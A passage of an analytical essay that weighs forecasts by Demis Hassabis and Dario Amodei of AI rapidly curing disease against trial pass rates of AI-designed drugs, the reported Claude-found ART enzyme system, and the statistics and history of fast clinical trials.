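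A drug counts as AI-designed here if machine-learning models proposed or substantially shaped its molecule. Rentosertib clearly meets this definition, IAM1363 probably does, and zasocitinib is a borderline case. Insilico benefits from a narrow definition. In the headline of its September release, it called the rentosertib trial the world's first phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug. The word "generative" matters because zasocitinib had already finished phase 3 trials by then.

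The opposite problem arises when AI finds a new use for an old drug. In early 2020 BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis tablet already on the market, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Trials supported the idea, and the FDA approved the drug for hospitalised Covid patients in 2022. If finding a new use counts as discovery, the first approval of an AI-discovered drug came more than four years ago. But nobody used AI to design the molecule, and most lists of AI-discovered drugs leave it out.

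### Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1

Individual drugs can succeed or fail for many reasons, so it is more useful to compare the trial pass rates of AI-designed drugs as a group with those of other drugs. The usual evidence is an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), which Dubach describes as the first systematic one. They found that AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1 between 80% and 90% of the time, against a historical average of 40% to 65%.

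The samples were small. By the end of 2023, 24 of the molecules had completed phase 1 and 21 had succeeded, or 87.5%. Only ten had completed phase 2, and four of those had succeeded. Standard statistical formulas give a plausible range of roughly 69% to 96% for the true phase 1 rate and about 17% to 69% for phase 2. The phase 2 range is wide enough to be consistent with either failure or a major improvement. Too few molecules had finished phase 3 to calculate a rate.

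For comparison, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, followed more than 9,700 drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. It found that 52% passed phase 1, 28.9% of those passed phase 2, 57.8% of those passed phase 3, and regulators approved 90.6% of the applications that followed. The table applies each set of rates to 100 drugs. The right-hand column uses the industry averages for phase 3 and approval, because no figures exist for AI-discovered drugs at those stages.

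| Number of drugs that | Industry average | AI-discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Enter phase 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Pass phase 1 | 52 | 88 |
| Pass phase 2 | 15 | 35 |
| Pass phase 3 | 9 | 20 |
| Win approval | 8 | 18 |

On these figures, AI more than doubles the number of approvals, and more of the gain comes from phase 1 than from phase 2. Of the 100 drugs, 13 would win approval if AI-discovered drugs did better than average only in phase 1, and 11 if they did better only in phase 2.

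Most of the drugs nonetheless fail in phase 2, where AI has the most room to help. Even at the AI rates, 12 or 13 of the 100 fail in phase 1 and more than 50 in phase 2. The industry's approvals would rise from 8 to 15 if AI made every drug pass phase 1 and changed nothing else, or to 27 if it instead did this for phase 2 alone. Passing phase 1 depends heavily on a molecule's design, whereas phase 2 is usually the first real test of whether acting on the drug's target helps patients. The phase 1 results therefore support the idea that AI is good at designing molecules, but they can't show whether it is good at understanding disease.

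There are also reasons to distrust the phase 1 advantage. One is the choice of baseline. AIAIAI.FYI cites figures from the FDA in which about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25% to 30% from phase 3. Against 70%, the lead of the AI-discovered drugs shrinks by half, and with only 24 drugs it could be luck. (The FDA's phase 3 figure is much lower than the trade association's, and would leave only about six of 100 ordinary drugs after phase 3.)

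Another reason is that a drug usually "passes" phase 1 when its owner decides to continue with it. A large company with dozens of drugs can more easily drop a mediocre one, whereas a small company that has told investors about its AI and has only one or two drugs in trials may continue anyway. If so, some of the extra drugs that pass phase 1 will fail in phase 2, and the table's figure of 18 approvals is too high. The AI companies may also have picked safer targets. Earlier drugs had already shown that HER2 and TYK2, for example, were worth pursuing.

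The dispute over definitions also affects the rates. Jayatunga and colleagues studied drugs from companies built around AI, including some old drugs for which AI had found new uses. An old drug has already been through safety trials, so it should pass phase 1 easily. With only 24 drugs in the sample, adding or removing two or three would change the rate by several percentage points.

Even if the 18% figure is right, it falls short of what the predictions need, and it counts drugs that are approved, whether or not they cure a disease. Isomorphic would have to put about 12 drugs into trials for each approval at the industry average, and between five and six at the AI rate. That improvement would be worth billions of dollars to the company and would matter a great deal to patients. If Isomorphic sent 300 drugs a year into trials, as in the earlier example, it would bring out 54 medicines a year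 instead of the 30 implied by Hassabis's own 10% success rate.

### Drugs from an earlier generation of AI

Hassabis and Amodei could both reply, with good reason, that these results come from older AI and can't refute a forecast about the AI of 2027. Insilico settled on rentosertib in early 2021, nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT, and Nimbus designed zasocitinib earlier still. Every drug in the 2024 analysis had entered trials by the end of 2023, before DeepMind published AlphaFold 3. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported that its newer design software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how drug-like molecules attach to unfamiliar proteins. General-purpose AI has improved even more over the same years.

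The same delay means that the trial results can't support the forecasts either. People who expect newer AI to do much better in phase 2 are relying on an argument about what intelligence can do, which no existing group of drugs can test. The argument is plausible for target selection, because a system that can read the whole literature on a disease, notice where experiments conflict and propose new ones might choose targets better than software that ranks proteins by a score. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will give an early hint, since AI chose the drug's target, but one result would not settle much. Zasocitinib's approval would not show whether AI chooses better targets, because its target was already known to work.

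Better design software probably can't raise phase 1 success rates much further, since they are already close to 90% if the small sample is right. It also wouldn't have saved much of the time rentosertib has taken. Insilico Medicine says its projects reach a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with two and a half to four years by traditional methods, and that it makes only 60 to 200 molecules for each one. Saving one to three years is a real achievement, and it fits part of what Hassabis said about faster design. But rentosertib then took about five and a half years to get from being chosen as a candidate to its first dose in phase 3. If the trial succeeds and Chinese regulators approve the drug in 2029, it will have taken about ten years from the search for a target to the market, which is the average Hassabis gives for drugs developed without AI. Some of that time went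 to raising money and planning trials, as is normal for a small company, and a richer company might have moved faster.

A drug designed with the best software of late 2026 would probably enter phase 1 in 2027 or 2028 and finish phase 2 in about 2030 or 2031. Direct evidence on whether today's AI chooses better targets won't be available until then, more than halfway through Hassabis's decade.

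## Dario Amodei's 2024 essay: a century of biology in five to ten years

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is probably the most detailed case by the head of an AI company for a rapid end to most disease. Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before he moved to AI, bases his argument on how biologists make discoveries, rather than on what AlphaFold did for protein structures, as Hassabis does. He calls his forecasts guesses, says they describe a world in which "everything goes right" with AI, and would like a group of experts to write a better version.

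### What starts the clock

The five to ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, by which Amodei means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials or directing experiments. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners have enough chips to run millions of copies, which can work separately or as a team, each roughly 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

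He gives no test for deciding when a system qualifies. AI could outdo laureates at mathematics years before it can run a laboratory, so two people who accept his definition could start counting the five to ten years at different times. His own estimate has already moved slightly later. The essay's most hopeful case put the deadline between 2031 and 2036. In June 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving with computing power for "only a year or two longer". That would start the five to ten years between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and put the deadline between 2032 and 2038.

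### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei rejects both the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He borrows his reasoning from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots barely helps if it has run out of planes. He applies the same reasoning to intelligence, asking how much faster a given task would go if the people doing it were smarter, and lists five things that would hold them up.

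| Limit | His example | Importance in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | High, as experiments often have to follow one another |
| Need for data | Physicists cannot choose between theories without a bigger particle accelerator | High, as clean data on cause and effect are scarce |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies will move under one another's gravity | High, as thousands of reactions in a cell affect one another |
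| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, and people's habits | Mostly at the trial stage |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Low |

He expects these limits to loosen over time. For example, AI might invent a cell-based test that replaces an animal experiment, or build the instrument that collects the missing data. His forecast depends on how quickly AI can get around them, and he admits that some of the delay may be unavoidable.

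### From one major discovery a year to ten

His argument for a tenfold acceleration goes like this:

1. A very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely.
2. Making these discoveries depends on skill more than on money or lengthy experiments.
3. Many of them, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.
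4. Powerful AI would supply an enormous number of skilled researchers, so it could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Most other progress in biology and medicine would follow.

At ten times the normal rate, 5 to 10 years of research would produce 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei's examples of major discoveries include CRISPR, a technique for editing genes; optogenetics, which uses light to make nerve cells fire; mRNA vaccines; and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He believes hundreds of discoveries like these are still to be made.

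Amodei then asks why the acceleration should not be a hundredfold. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, though both are at least 100 times the current pace. He thinks a single year is too short because experiments and new equipment take a certain time, and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they cannot work out by logic. AI could run many projects side by side, but each would still take this minimum time. The forecast holds if that minimum is a few years and fails if it is 15, and the essay contains no estimate of it for biology as a whole.

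Amodei's claim that one discovery a year drives more than half of progress is also an impression, as he acknowledges with "perhaps" and "arguably". He does not say how he measured progress, and his list mixes recent techniques with the 19th-century germ theory of disease. If major discoveries account for about half of progress and come ten times faster while the rest continues at today's pace, progress as a whole would be 5.5 times faster, and 5 to 10 years would bring about 27 to 55 years' worth. To reach a century's worth, AI would have to speed up the other half too, and Amodei expects it to perform or direct nearly everything that biologists do.

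Progress in biology also differs from progress in health. Earl Ford and colleagues estimated in 2007 that about 47% of the fall in American deaths from coronary heart disease between 1980 and 2000 came from treatments, and about 44% from changes in risk factors, such as less smoking and lower blood pressure. Few of these gains came from laboratory tools like those on Amodei's list.

When such a tool does lead to a medicine, the process can take more than a decade. Researchers turned CRISPR into a gene editor in 2012, and the first treatment based on it, one of the two sickle-cell therapies, won approval at the end of 2023. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published the chemical change that made mRNA vaccines practical in 2005, 15 years before the first of those vaccines reached the public. Amodei argues that trials could take only about a year for drugs that work very well. Unless the other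 steps also get faster, discoveries from the second half of his compressed century will reach few patients before it ends.

### Skill and the history of CRISPR

Amodei infers the importance of skill partly from the fact that the same few people keep making these discoveries. Lockwood, in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, a set of reader's notes, calls this "a powerfully compelling argument", and examples are easy to find. Feng Zhang of MIT helped to develop optogenetics as a graduate student and later led one of the first teams to edit human cells with CRISPR. His MIT colleague Edward Boyden co-invented optogenetics and then expansion microscopy, which swells a tissue sample so that a microscope can pick out finer detail. But successful scientists also attract more money, better equipment and the best students. Their record is consistent with Amodei's view, but it doesn't show how much of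 their success is due to intelligence rather than these advantages.

He also says that many discoveries came years later than they could have. His main example is CRISPR, which he says scientists had known since the 1980s was part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use to edit genes. But when Japanese researchers noticed the odd repeating sequence in the DNA of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in 1987, they had no idea what it did. Three groups proposed in 2005 that it was part of an immune system, and scientists at the food company Danisco confirmed this in 2007 using bacteria that make yogurt. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed in 2012 that they could program the system to cut DNA wherever they chose, so the step Amodei describes took five to seven years rather than 25.

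Most of the delay came earlier, while nobody knew what the repeats were for. The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica worked it out by comparing the stretches of DNA between the repeats with public databases. According to a 2016 history by the geneticist Eric Lander, Mojica had tried this before and found nothing. It worked in 2003 because the databases had grown, and one stretch now matched a virus that infects *E. coli*. A cleverer scientist could not have found the match before it was in the databases, but might have guessed the answer and sequenced some viruses to check. Several journals then rejected Mojica's paper, delaying its publication until 2005. That delay does fit Amodei's complaint that scientists often fail to support promising ideas.

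Two other parts of this history count against Amodei's argument. Three groups reached the immune-system idea independently, and in 2012 Virginijus Šikšnys's team in Lithuania showed much the same thing as Doudna and Charpentier within a few months of them. Such close timing suggests that earlier work had made the discovery possible, and that an extra genius might have brought it forward by months. The work also relied on cheap DNA sequencing, which is on Amodei's own list of major discoveries but was no neglected side project, since it owes a great deal to large public budgets. The effort began with an international project that cost about $3 billion, and the price of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 by 2021.

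The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that American research effort had grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s without speeding up economic growth. They also found signs of diminishing returns in research on cancer and heart disease. This does not refute Amodei, because he is talking about researchers who are better than any alive, not just more numerous. But it makes his "at least ten times" look like a bold guess, since earlier increases in the number of researchers brought much less than proportionate gains.

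### How independent the discoveries are

The argument relies heavily on parallel work. A million copies of an AI can investigate a million separate questions at once, but if each question depends on the previous answer, most of the copies have to wait.

Several of Amodei's examples depended on earlier discoveries. Optogenetics needed both a light-sensitive protein from algae and engineered viruses to carry its gene into nerve cells. The Covid vaccines needed Karikó and Weissman's chemical change to mRNA, tiny droplets of fat to protect it, and detailed electron microscope images of viral proteins. Even AlphaFold, which he offers as proof that AI can solve biological problems, was trained on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out.

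Suppose, for example, that curing a disease takes a chain of eight discoveries, and each needs two years of experiments before the next can start. The chain takes 16 years however many AI copies work on it. To finish in eight years, AI would have to halve the time for each round of experiments or skip half the steps. Amodei may still be right that most discoveries are independent, in which case the total number made each year could rise sharply. But curing a particular disease requires completing every step in its chain, and nobody knows how many steps remain for Alzheimer's.

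### Data that do not exist

Many biologists doubt AI for the more basic reason that it can only learn from data somebody has collected. A few weeks after Amodei's essay appeared, Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the publisher Asimov Press, wrote a sympathetic reply, *Levers for Biological Progress*. McCarty doubts that biology could make full use of a superintelligence today, because it has so few high-quality datasets. Even in *E. coli*, the best-studied microbe, hundreds of the roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes have no known function. Nobody can tell whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it.

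Some data are missing because nobody has had the right instrument to collect them. Most methods for studying the molecules in a cell capture one moment and reveal little about how the cell changes. McCarty also gives the example of glycoRNAs, which are RNA molecules with sugars attached. The standard methods for studying RNA filtered them out, so nobody had seen them until a few years ago, and an AI could not have found them by reading every earlier paper on RNA.

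Amodei anticipated this objection, which he summarises as "garbage in, garbage out". He answers that people who raise it are thinking of AI as a way to analyse data, whereas he means a virtual biologist that does the whole job. It would design experiments, invent new instruments, and control laboratory robots or tell people what to do, as a professor directs graduate students, so it could collect any data it lacked.

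This answers the objection in principle, but it makes progress depend on how fast laboratories can work. McCarty notes that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which almost every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. The price of making DNA fell by a factor of 200 over 25 years, to about ten cents per letter, but has not fallen since 2020. The United States has a little over 500,000 life scientists. If a million copies of an AI each designed one experiment a day, each of those scientists would have to start about two new experiments a day to keep up.

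Robots could take over much of this work, though McCarty doubts this will happen soon. He quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that failed for six months before his team found that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with the reaction. To find the leak, a robot would have had to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

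Amodei says in a footnote that AI could also need fewer experiments by choosing them better. But it would have to eliminate many of them. If experiments take up five years of a ten-year project, finishing the project in one year would mean cutting them to one year, even if the thinking took no time.

McCarty and Amodei agree on what slows biology down, and differ mainly on the order of improvements. McCarty thinks people need to make experiments faster and measurements better before AI can be most useful, and that they could do this without AI, though probably more slowly. Amodei expects AI to build the better tools itself. If McCarty is right, some of the delay will come after powerful AI arrives, and the first years of Amodei's decade will be spent building laboratories and collecting data.

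### The enzyme system that Claude found

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic set up a biology group with its own laboratory in the San Francisco area to test whether AI can speed up the kind of discovery that Amodei described. Anthropic announced the group's first result on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which links to the biology section of his essay and notes that CRISPR began as an unusual repeat in the DNA of bacteria. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Amodei announced a "Claude-led discovery" of a molecular machine that might be a new way of editing genes.

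Anthropic's scientists chose to study reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and have many uses in biotechnology. They gave Claude one instruction, to find new systems built around these enzymes in a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent (a copy of the model given a task) planned and did each piece of work, and another reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and wrote 19 reports for the scientists.

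One agent found the system that Anthropic announced while pursuing a tangent. It was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the scientific literature before filing its report. According to Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, this matters because ordinary software sorts DNA by features that someone has chosen in advance, so it misses other oddities. Experts have had to spot those by looking at the sequences, and there are far too many sequences for them to read.

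ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases) is a system found in jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a previously known enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. In CRISPR, a similar row stores the guides that direct an enzyme to its target. Constantin reports that the few known systems with this combination of features can all cut, copy or paste DNA, which is why ART might be useful for gene editing.

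| Question | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does the row of repeats exist, next to the enzyme? | Yes |
| Does the virus make RNA from it? | Yes, as a set of distinct short RNAs, up to 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection |
| Does the enzyme work? | Not shown |
| Does it use those RNAs? | Not shown |
| What does the system do for the virus? | Unknown |
| Can it edit genes? | No evidence |

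Amodei himself wrote that its usefulness "(if any)" was not yet clear (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months*, 2026). When Anthropic revised its announcement in late October, it still described the function as unknown.

Other biologists disagreed about how significant this was. Feng Zhang called it "genuinely intriguing". Lucas Harrington, a biologist, argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). In 2025, Zhang's team described TIGR, another family of RNA-guided systems. MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* reports that the team could already reprogram it to target any DNA sequence they wanted. By contrast, ART is much closer to CRISPR in 1987, when researchers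 had noticed the repeats but did not understand them.

Another team may also have found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, came across these enzymes in 2022 and says his team had known about the repeats for more than a year. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding", according to Recul. His team had not published its work but had shared some of it with Claude while writing code and drafts, and he wondered whether Anthropic had trained later models on those conversations. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and knows of no earlier publication describing ART. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", according to Bot Mutiny.

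The scientists' share of the work is also in dispute. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Those authors chose the family of enzymes, and after the initial search they directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. People also did all the laboratory work. Amodei says Claude may operate the equipment one day, but it does not yet.

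The result gives limited support to the premise about skill. An AI found something nobody had told it to look for, identified it as unusual and checked whether it was new, all within a day. Amodei is counting on this ability, and Anthropic can run the same kind of search on other enzymes. But after one laboratory quickly noticed the CRISPR repeats, understanding them took two decades. Mestre's team had likewise studied the enzymes for four years and still had not published. The evidence for a tenfold acceleration would be stronger if Anthropic's laboratory worked out what ART does within a year or two, or if several of Claude's finds became tools that other biologists wanted to use.

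### What a century of progress would do for each disease

If the argument is right, AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei estimates what that would bring by asking what human scientists would have achieved in that many years without AI. He says his list of advances rests on no rigorous method and "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details".

| Condition | Forecast | His reservations |
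|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving hospital germs may resist; eradication depends on poverty |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases both down by 95% or more | Likely the hardest to destroy; some rare cancers may remain |
| Genetic disease | Most of it prevented by screening embryos, and most existing patients cured | Diseases that affect cells throughout the body may come last |
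| Alzheimer's | Prevention | Existing damage may be very difficult to reverse |
| Heart disease, diabetes and most other illness | Better treatment | None specific; he thinks most are easier than cancer |
| Mental illness | Most of it cured or very effectively treated | He is not an expert; conditions rooted in the brain's structure may be harder |
| Ageing | Lifespan doubled to 150 | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the ten years |

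The forecasts rest on past trends of very different strength. Vaccines and antibiotics have already greatly reduced the harm from infections, but progress against mental illness has been poor. Doctors have had drugs for schizophrenia since the 1950s, and US regulators did not approve one that does not act on the same dopamine receptors until 2024. Amodei thinks human scientists would cure or prevent most mental illness within a century, but the last 70 years of drug development give little reason to expect it.

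Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan extends a past trend to a different problem. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75, largely because far fewer children died, and that gain cannot be repeated. The longest human life on record is 122 years, and curing every cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, so reaching 150 would mean slowing ageing itself. Amodei accepts that the methods would have to be different, and points to drugs that lengthen the lives of rats by 25% to 50%.

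Cancer is the only disease for which he gives both a yearly trend and a numerical target. He writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades, which puts human science on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate would fall by about 87% in 100 years (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and a 95% cut would take about 148 years.

The 2% figure may also be too high. The American Cancer Society calculates that the US cancer death rate fell by 34% between 1991 and 2022, or about 1.3% a year.

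| | Falling 2% a year | Falling 1.3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate left after 50 years | 36% | 52% |
| Death rate left after 100 years | 13% | 27% |
| Time needed for a 95% cut | 148 years | 229 years |

If AI delivers the full century of progress and the 2% trend holds, cancer deaths would fall by 87%, which fits Amodei's looser statement that "most" would be eliminated. His 95% figure does not follow from the trend, which would take 148 years to reach it. AI would have to speed up cancer research about 15 times to fit that progress into ten years, or about 30 times to fit it into five. Amodei could fairly reply that progress does not have to follow a smooth curve, and that a drug that stopped tumours at an early stage could cut deaths much faster. His forecast would then depend on that hoped-for drug rather than on the trend of the past few decades.

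Smoking also fell substantially over those decades, which prevented many lung cancer deaths and owed little to new laboratory tools. AI cannot produce that gain again among people who have already quit smoking. Amodei predicts a 95% cut in new cases as well as deaths, but the rate of new cases in the United States has fallen much less than the death rate since the early 1990s.

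## Whether human trials could be finished in time

Amodei expects human trials to take far less time once AI produces much better drugs. In his 2024 essay, he accepts that bureaucracy slows trials but argues that much of the delay comes from testing drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". He says the average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge studies to measure both. He thinks a drug that worked really well could get through the whole process in about a year, which would leave time for "a few tries" within the five to ten years he predicts.

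### Why a very effective drug needs a smaller trial

The statistics of trials support a good part of this argument. In a two-arm trial, researchers assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo and count events such as heart attacks, relapses or deaths. A formula that the statistician David Schoenfeld published in 1983 gives the number of events they need across both groups:

events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln HR)²

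- HR is the hazard ratio, the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate on the placebo. A drug that cuts the rate by 20% has a hazard ratio of 0.8.
- ln is the natural logarithm. ln HR is zero for a drug that does nothing and moves further from zero as the effect grows.
- 1.96 limits false alarms. It gives a useless drug a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference.
- 0.84 limits missed discoveries. It gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the drug really works that well.
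- 4 applies when the two groups are the same size.

The formula comes from comparing the drug's effect with chance variation. After e events, chance scatters the measured ln HR by about 2/√e (its standard error). To meet both limits, the true ln HR has to lie 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. Solving for e gives the formula.

The number of events a trial needs does not depend on how long it lasts or how quickly patients join, according to oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints*. Those factors affect how long researchers must wait for the events. The last column of the table assumes a trial of 10,000 people who all start on the same day, in which 1% of the placebo group has an event each year.

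| Cut in the event rate | Events needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 630 | 7 years |
| 50% | about 65 | 10 months |
| 70% | about 22 | 4 months |

The figure of 22 is approximate, because another formula gives 27. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* notes that the two formulas differ most when the effect is large. With either figure, Amodei is right that a much better drug can shorten the wait from years to months.

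### What effect size does not shorten

Amodei repeated the one-year figure in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, this time attributing it to AI designing better drugs. Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, for which rats are an unusually good animal model and 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are infrequent. They cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and only two new drugs remain in late-stage development.

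This is a good answer to what Amodei told Patel, but it answers his essay less fully, because the essay was about drugs with large effects rather than drugs likely to pass. The osteoporosis drug denosumab is a better test. In its main trial, published in 2009, it cut new spinal fractures by 68%. By the formula, about 25 fractures would have been enough to show this, but the trial ran for three years and recorded roughly 350. The researchers also had to measure hip fractures, which are rarer and fell by less, and check the safety of a drug that women would take for years.

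Safety requirements set a minimum length for many other trials. For drugs taken long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening, regulators follow a guideline that the FDA published in the United States as *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). It calls for a total of about 1,500 people to take the drug, at least 100 of them for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious side effect, the FDA can be reasonably sure that the true rate over a year is no higher than 3%. A 3% rate would still mean serious side effects for 30,000 people if a million took a preventive drug.

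A drug can even fail to meet this requirement because it acts quickly. In January 2023 the FDA refused early approval to donanemab, Eli Lilly's antibody against amyloid. The only deficiency the agency named was that fewer than 100 patients had taken the drug for 12 months. According to AJMC, the company explained that the drug had cleared amyloid from patients' brains so quickly that too few stayed on it for a full year. The drug only slowed their decline, however. The FDA approved donanemab in July 2024, after a larger trial.

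One year of treatment cannot fit into a one-year process that also includes recruiting patients, finding a safe dose and reviewing the results. Regulators could waive the requirement for a year of treatment if a drug were exceptional, and they are more flexible about fatal diseases. But heart disease and mental illness, two of the four conditions Amodei named to investors, mostly need drugs that people take for years.

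### Covid-19 vaccines

Amodei's main example of speed is the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19, which he says regulators approved in nine months. That is the time from the first human dose of Moderna's vaccine to its emergency authorisation in the United States. An emergency authorisation is temporary and requires less evidence than full approval.

| Vaccine | First human dose | Emergency authorisation | Full US approval |
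|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 16 March 2020 | 18 December 2020 (9 months) | 31 January 2022 (22 months) |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 23 April 2020 | 11 December 2020 (under 8 months) | 23 August 2021 (16 months) |

For people who wanted a vaccine, the first date mattered more, so nine months is a fair measure of how soon a medicine can reach the public in an emergency. Pfizer's trial also illustrates the formula. It enrolled about 43,000 people and gave a clear result after 170 cases of Covid, 162 of them in the placebo group.

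Those cases accumulated within four months because a pandemic was spreading where the volunteers lived. Governments also ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies prepared each phase before the previous one had finished. An AI-designed heart drug would have none of these advantages unless governments chose to treat heart disease as an emergency.

The nine months also leave out earlier research, including the work on mRNA chemistry published in 2005. CureVac began testing an mRNA rabies vaccine in people in 2013, and Moderna began a trial of an mRNA flu vaccine in 2015. Counted from 2013, this kind of vaccine took seven years to go from its first human test to an authorised product. Amodei could reply that AI would also build such platforms, which each new drug could then use. This seems plausible for vaccines, where one design can be used against many germs,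 but much less so for Alzheimer's, where nobody has a working platform.

Amodei adds that the Covid vaccines "arguably should have been approved in ~2 months". The large efficacy trials started in late July 2020, four months after the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine. To approve a vaccine that quickly, regulators would have had to rely on antibody levels in a few dozen volunteers, or on trials that deliberately infected people.

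### Imatinib

Imatinib, sold as Gleevec, is a better guide to what a very effective drug can do outside a pandemic. It treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer in which two fused genes produce an overactive enzyme. Imatinib blocks that enzyme. Nicholas Lydon and Alex Matter began searching for such a drug in 1987, and doctors gave it to the first patients in June 1998, according to the American Society of Hematology's *Milestones in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia*.

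In the phase 1 trial of imatinib (Gleevec), blood counts returned to normal in 98% of patients who took at least 300 mg a day. These patients were in the early, chronic stage of chronic myeloid leukemia and had not done well on the previous standard drug. Two of the 53 who responded relapsed over a typical follow-up of about nine months, according to *Imatinib in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia*. The FDA reviewed the drug in under three months and approved it while phase 2 trials were still running, OncLive reports. The approval, on 10 May 2001, was the fastest yet for a cancer drug, according to OHSU's *FDA Approval of Gleevec "Leukemia Pill" Fastest Ever for Anti-Cancer Therapy* (2001).

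Amodei is right that a large effect speeds up trials, but the trials and review of imatinib, one of the most effective cancer drugs ever made, still took two years and eleven months. Some of that time was avoidable, because its maker, Novartis, at first doubted that such a rare disease was worth the expense. Imatinib is also a treatment, not a cure, by the definition used here, because most patients have to keep taking it. Showing that a drug cures a cancer takes longer, because doctors have to stop the treatment and wait to see whether the disease returns.

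Drug makers have since barely improved on imatinib's time. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) reports that osimertinib, for lung cancer, had the shortest clinical development time of the new drugs approved in the United States between 2010 and 2020, at 984 days, or 2.7 years. Elexacaftor, for cystic fibrosis, was second at 1,043 days. *Accelerating Drug Development* (Smith, Hart and colleagues) gives a time of about 2.8 years for the lung cancer drug sotorasib.

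Sotorasib was developed quickly because the FDA accepted tumour shrinkage, which doctors can see on a scan within weeks, as grounds for early approval. Tumour shrinkage is a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for the outcome that patients care about. The size of the drug's effect had little to do with its speed: it shrank tumours in only about 36% of patients, and in a later trial it delayed the growth of the cancer by about a month compared with chemotherapy, without lengthening life. Brown and colleagues found that accelerated approval, which usually relies on a surrogate endpoint, was associated with about 3.0 fewer years of development. "Breakthrough" status, which the FDA gives to drugs that look much better than existing ones, was associated with only 1.3 fewer. These are correlations, but they suggest that having something quick to measure shortens development more than having a very good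 drug.

### Preventing Alzheimer's

Amodei predicted that AI would make it possible to prevent Alzheimer's, but regulators do not trust any quick measurement of whether a treatment does so. Amyloid begins to build up in the brain more than a decade before symptoms appear. Eli Lilly is testing whether donanemab can delay those symptoms in people who have the build-up but still think normally. *Donanemab in preclinical Alzheimer's disease* (Yaari, Holdridge and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company screened 63,124 people over two and a half years, mostly with a blood test, and enrolled 2,196.

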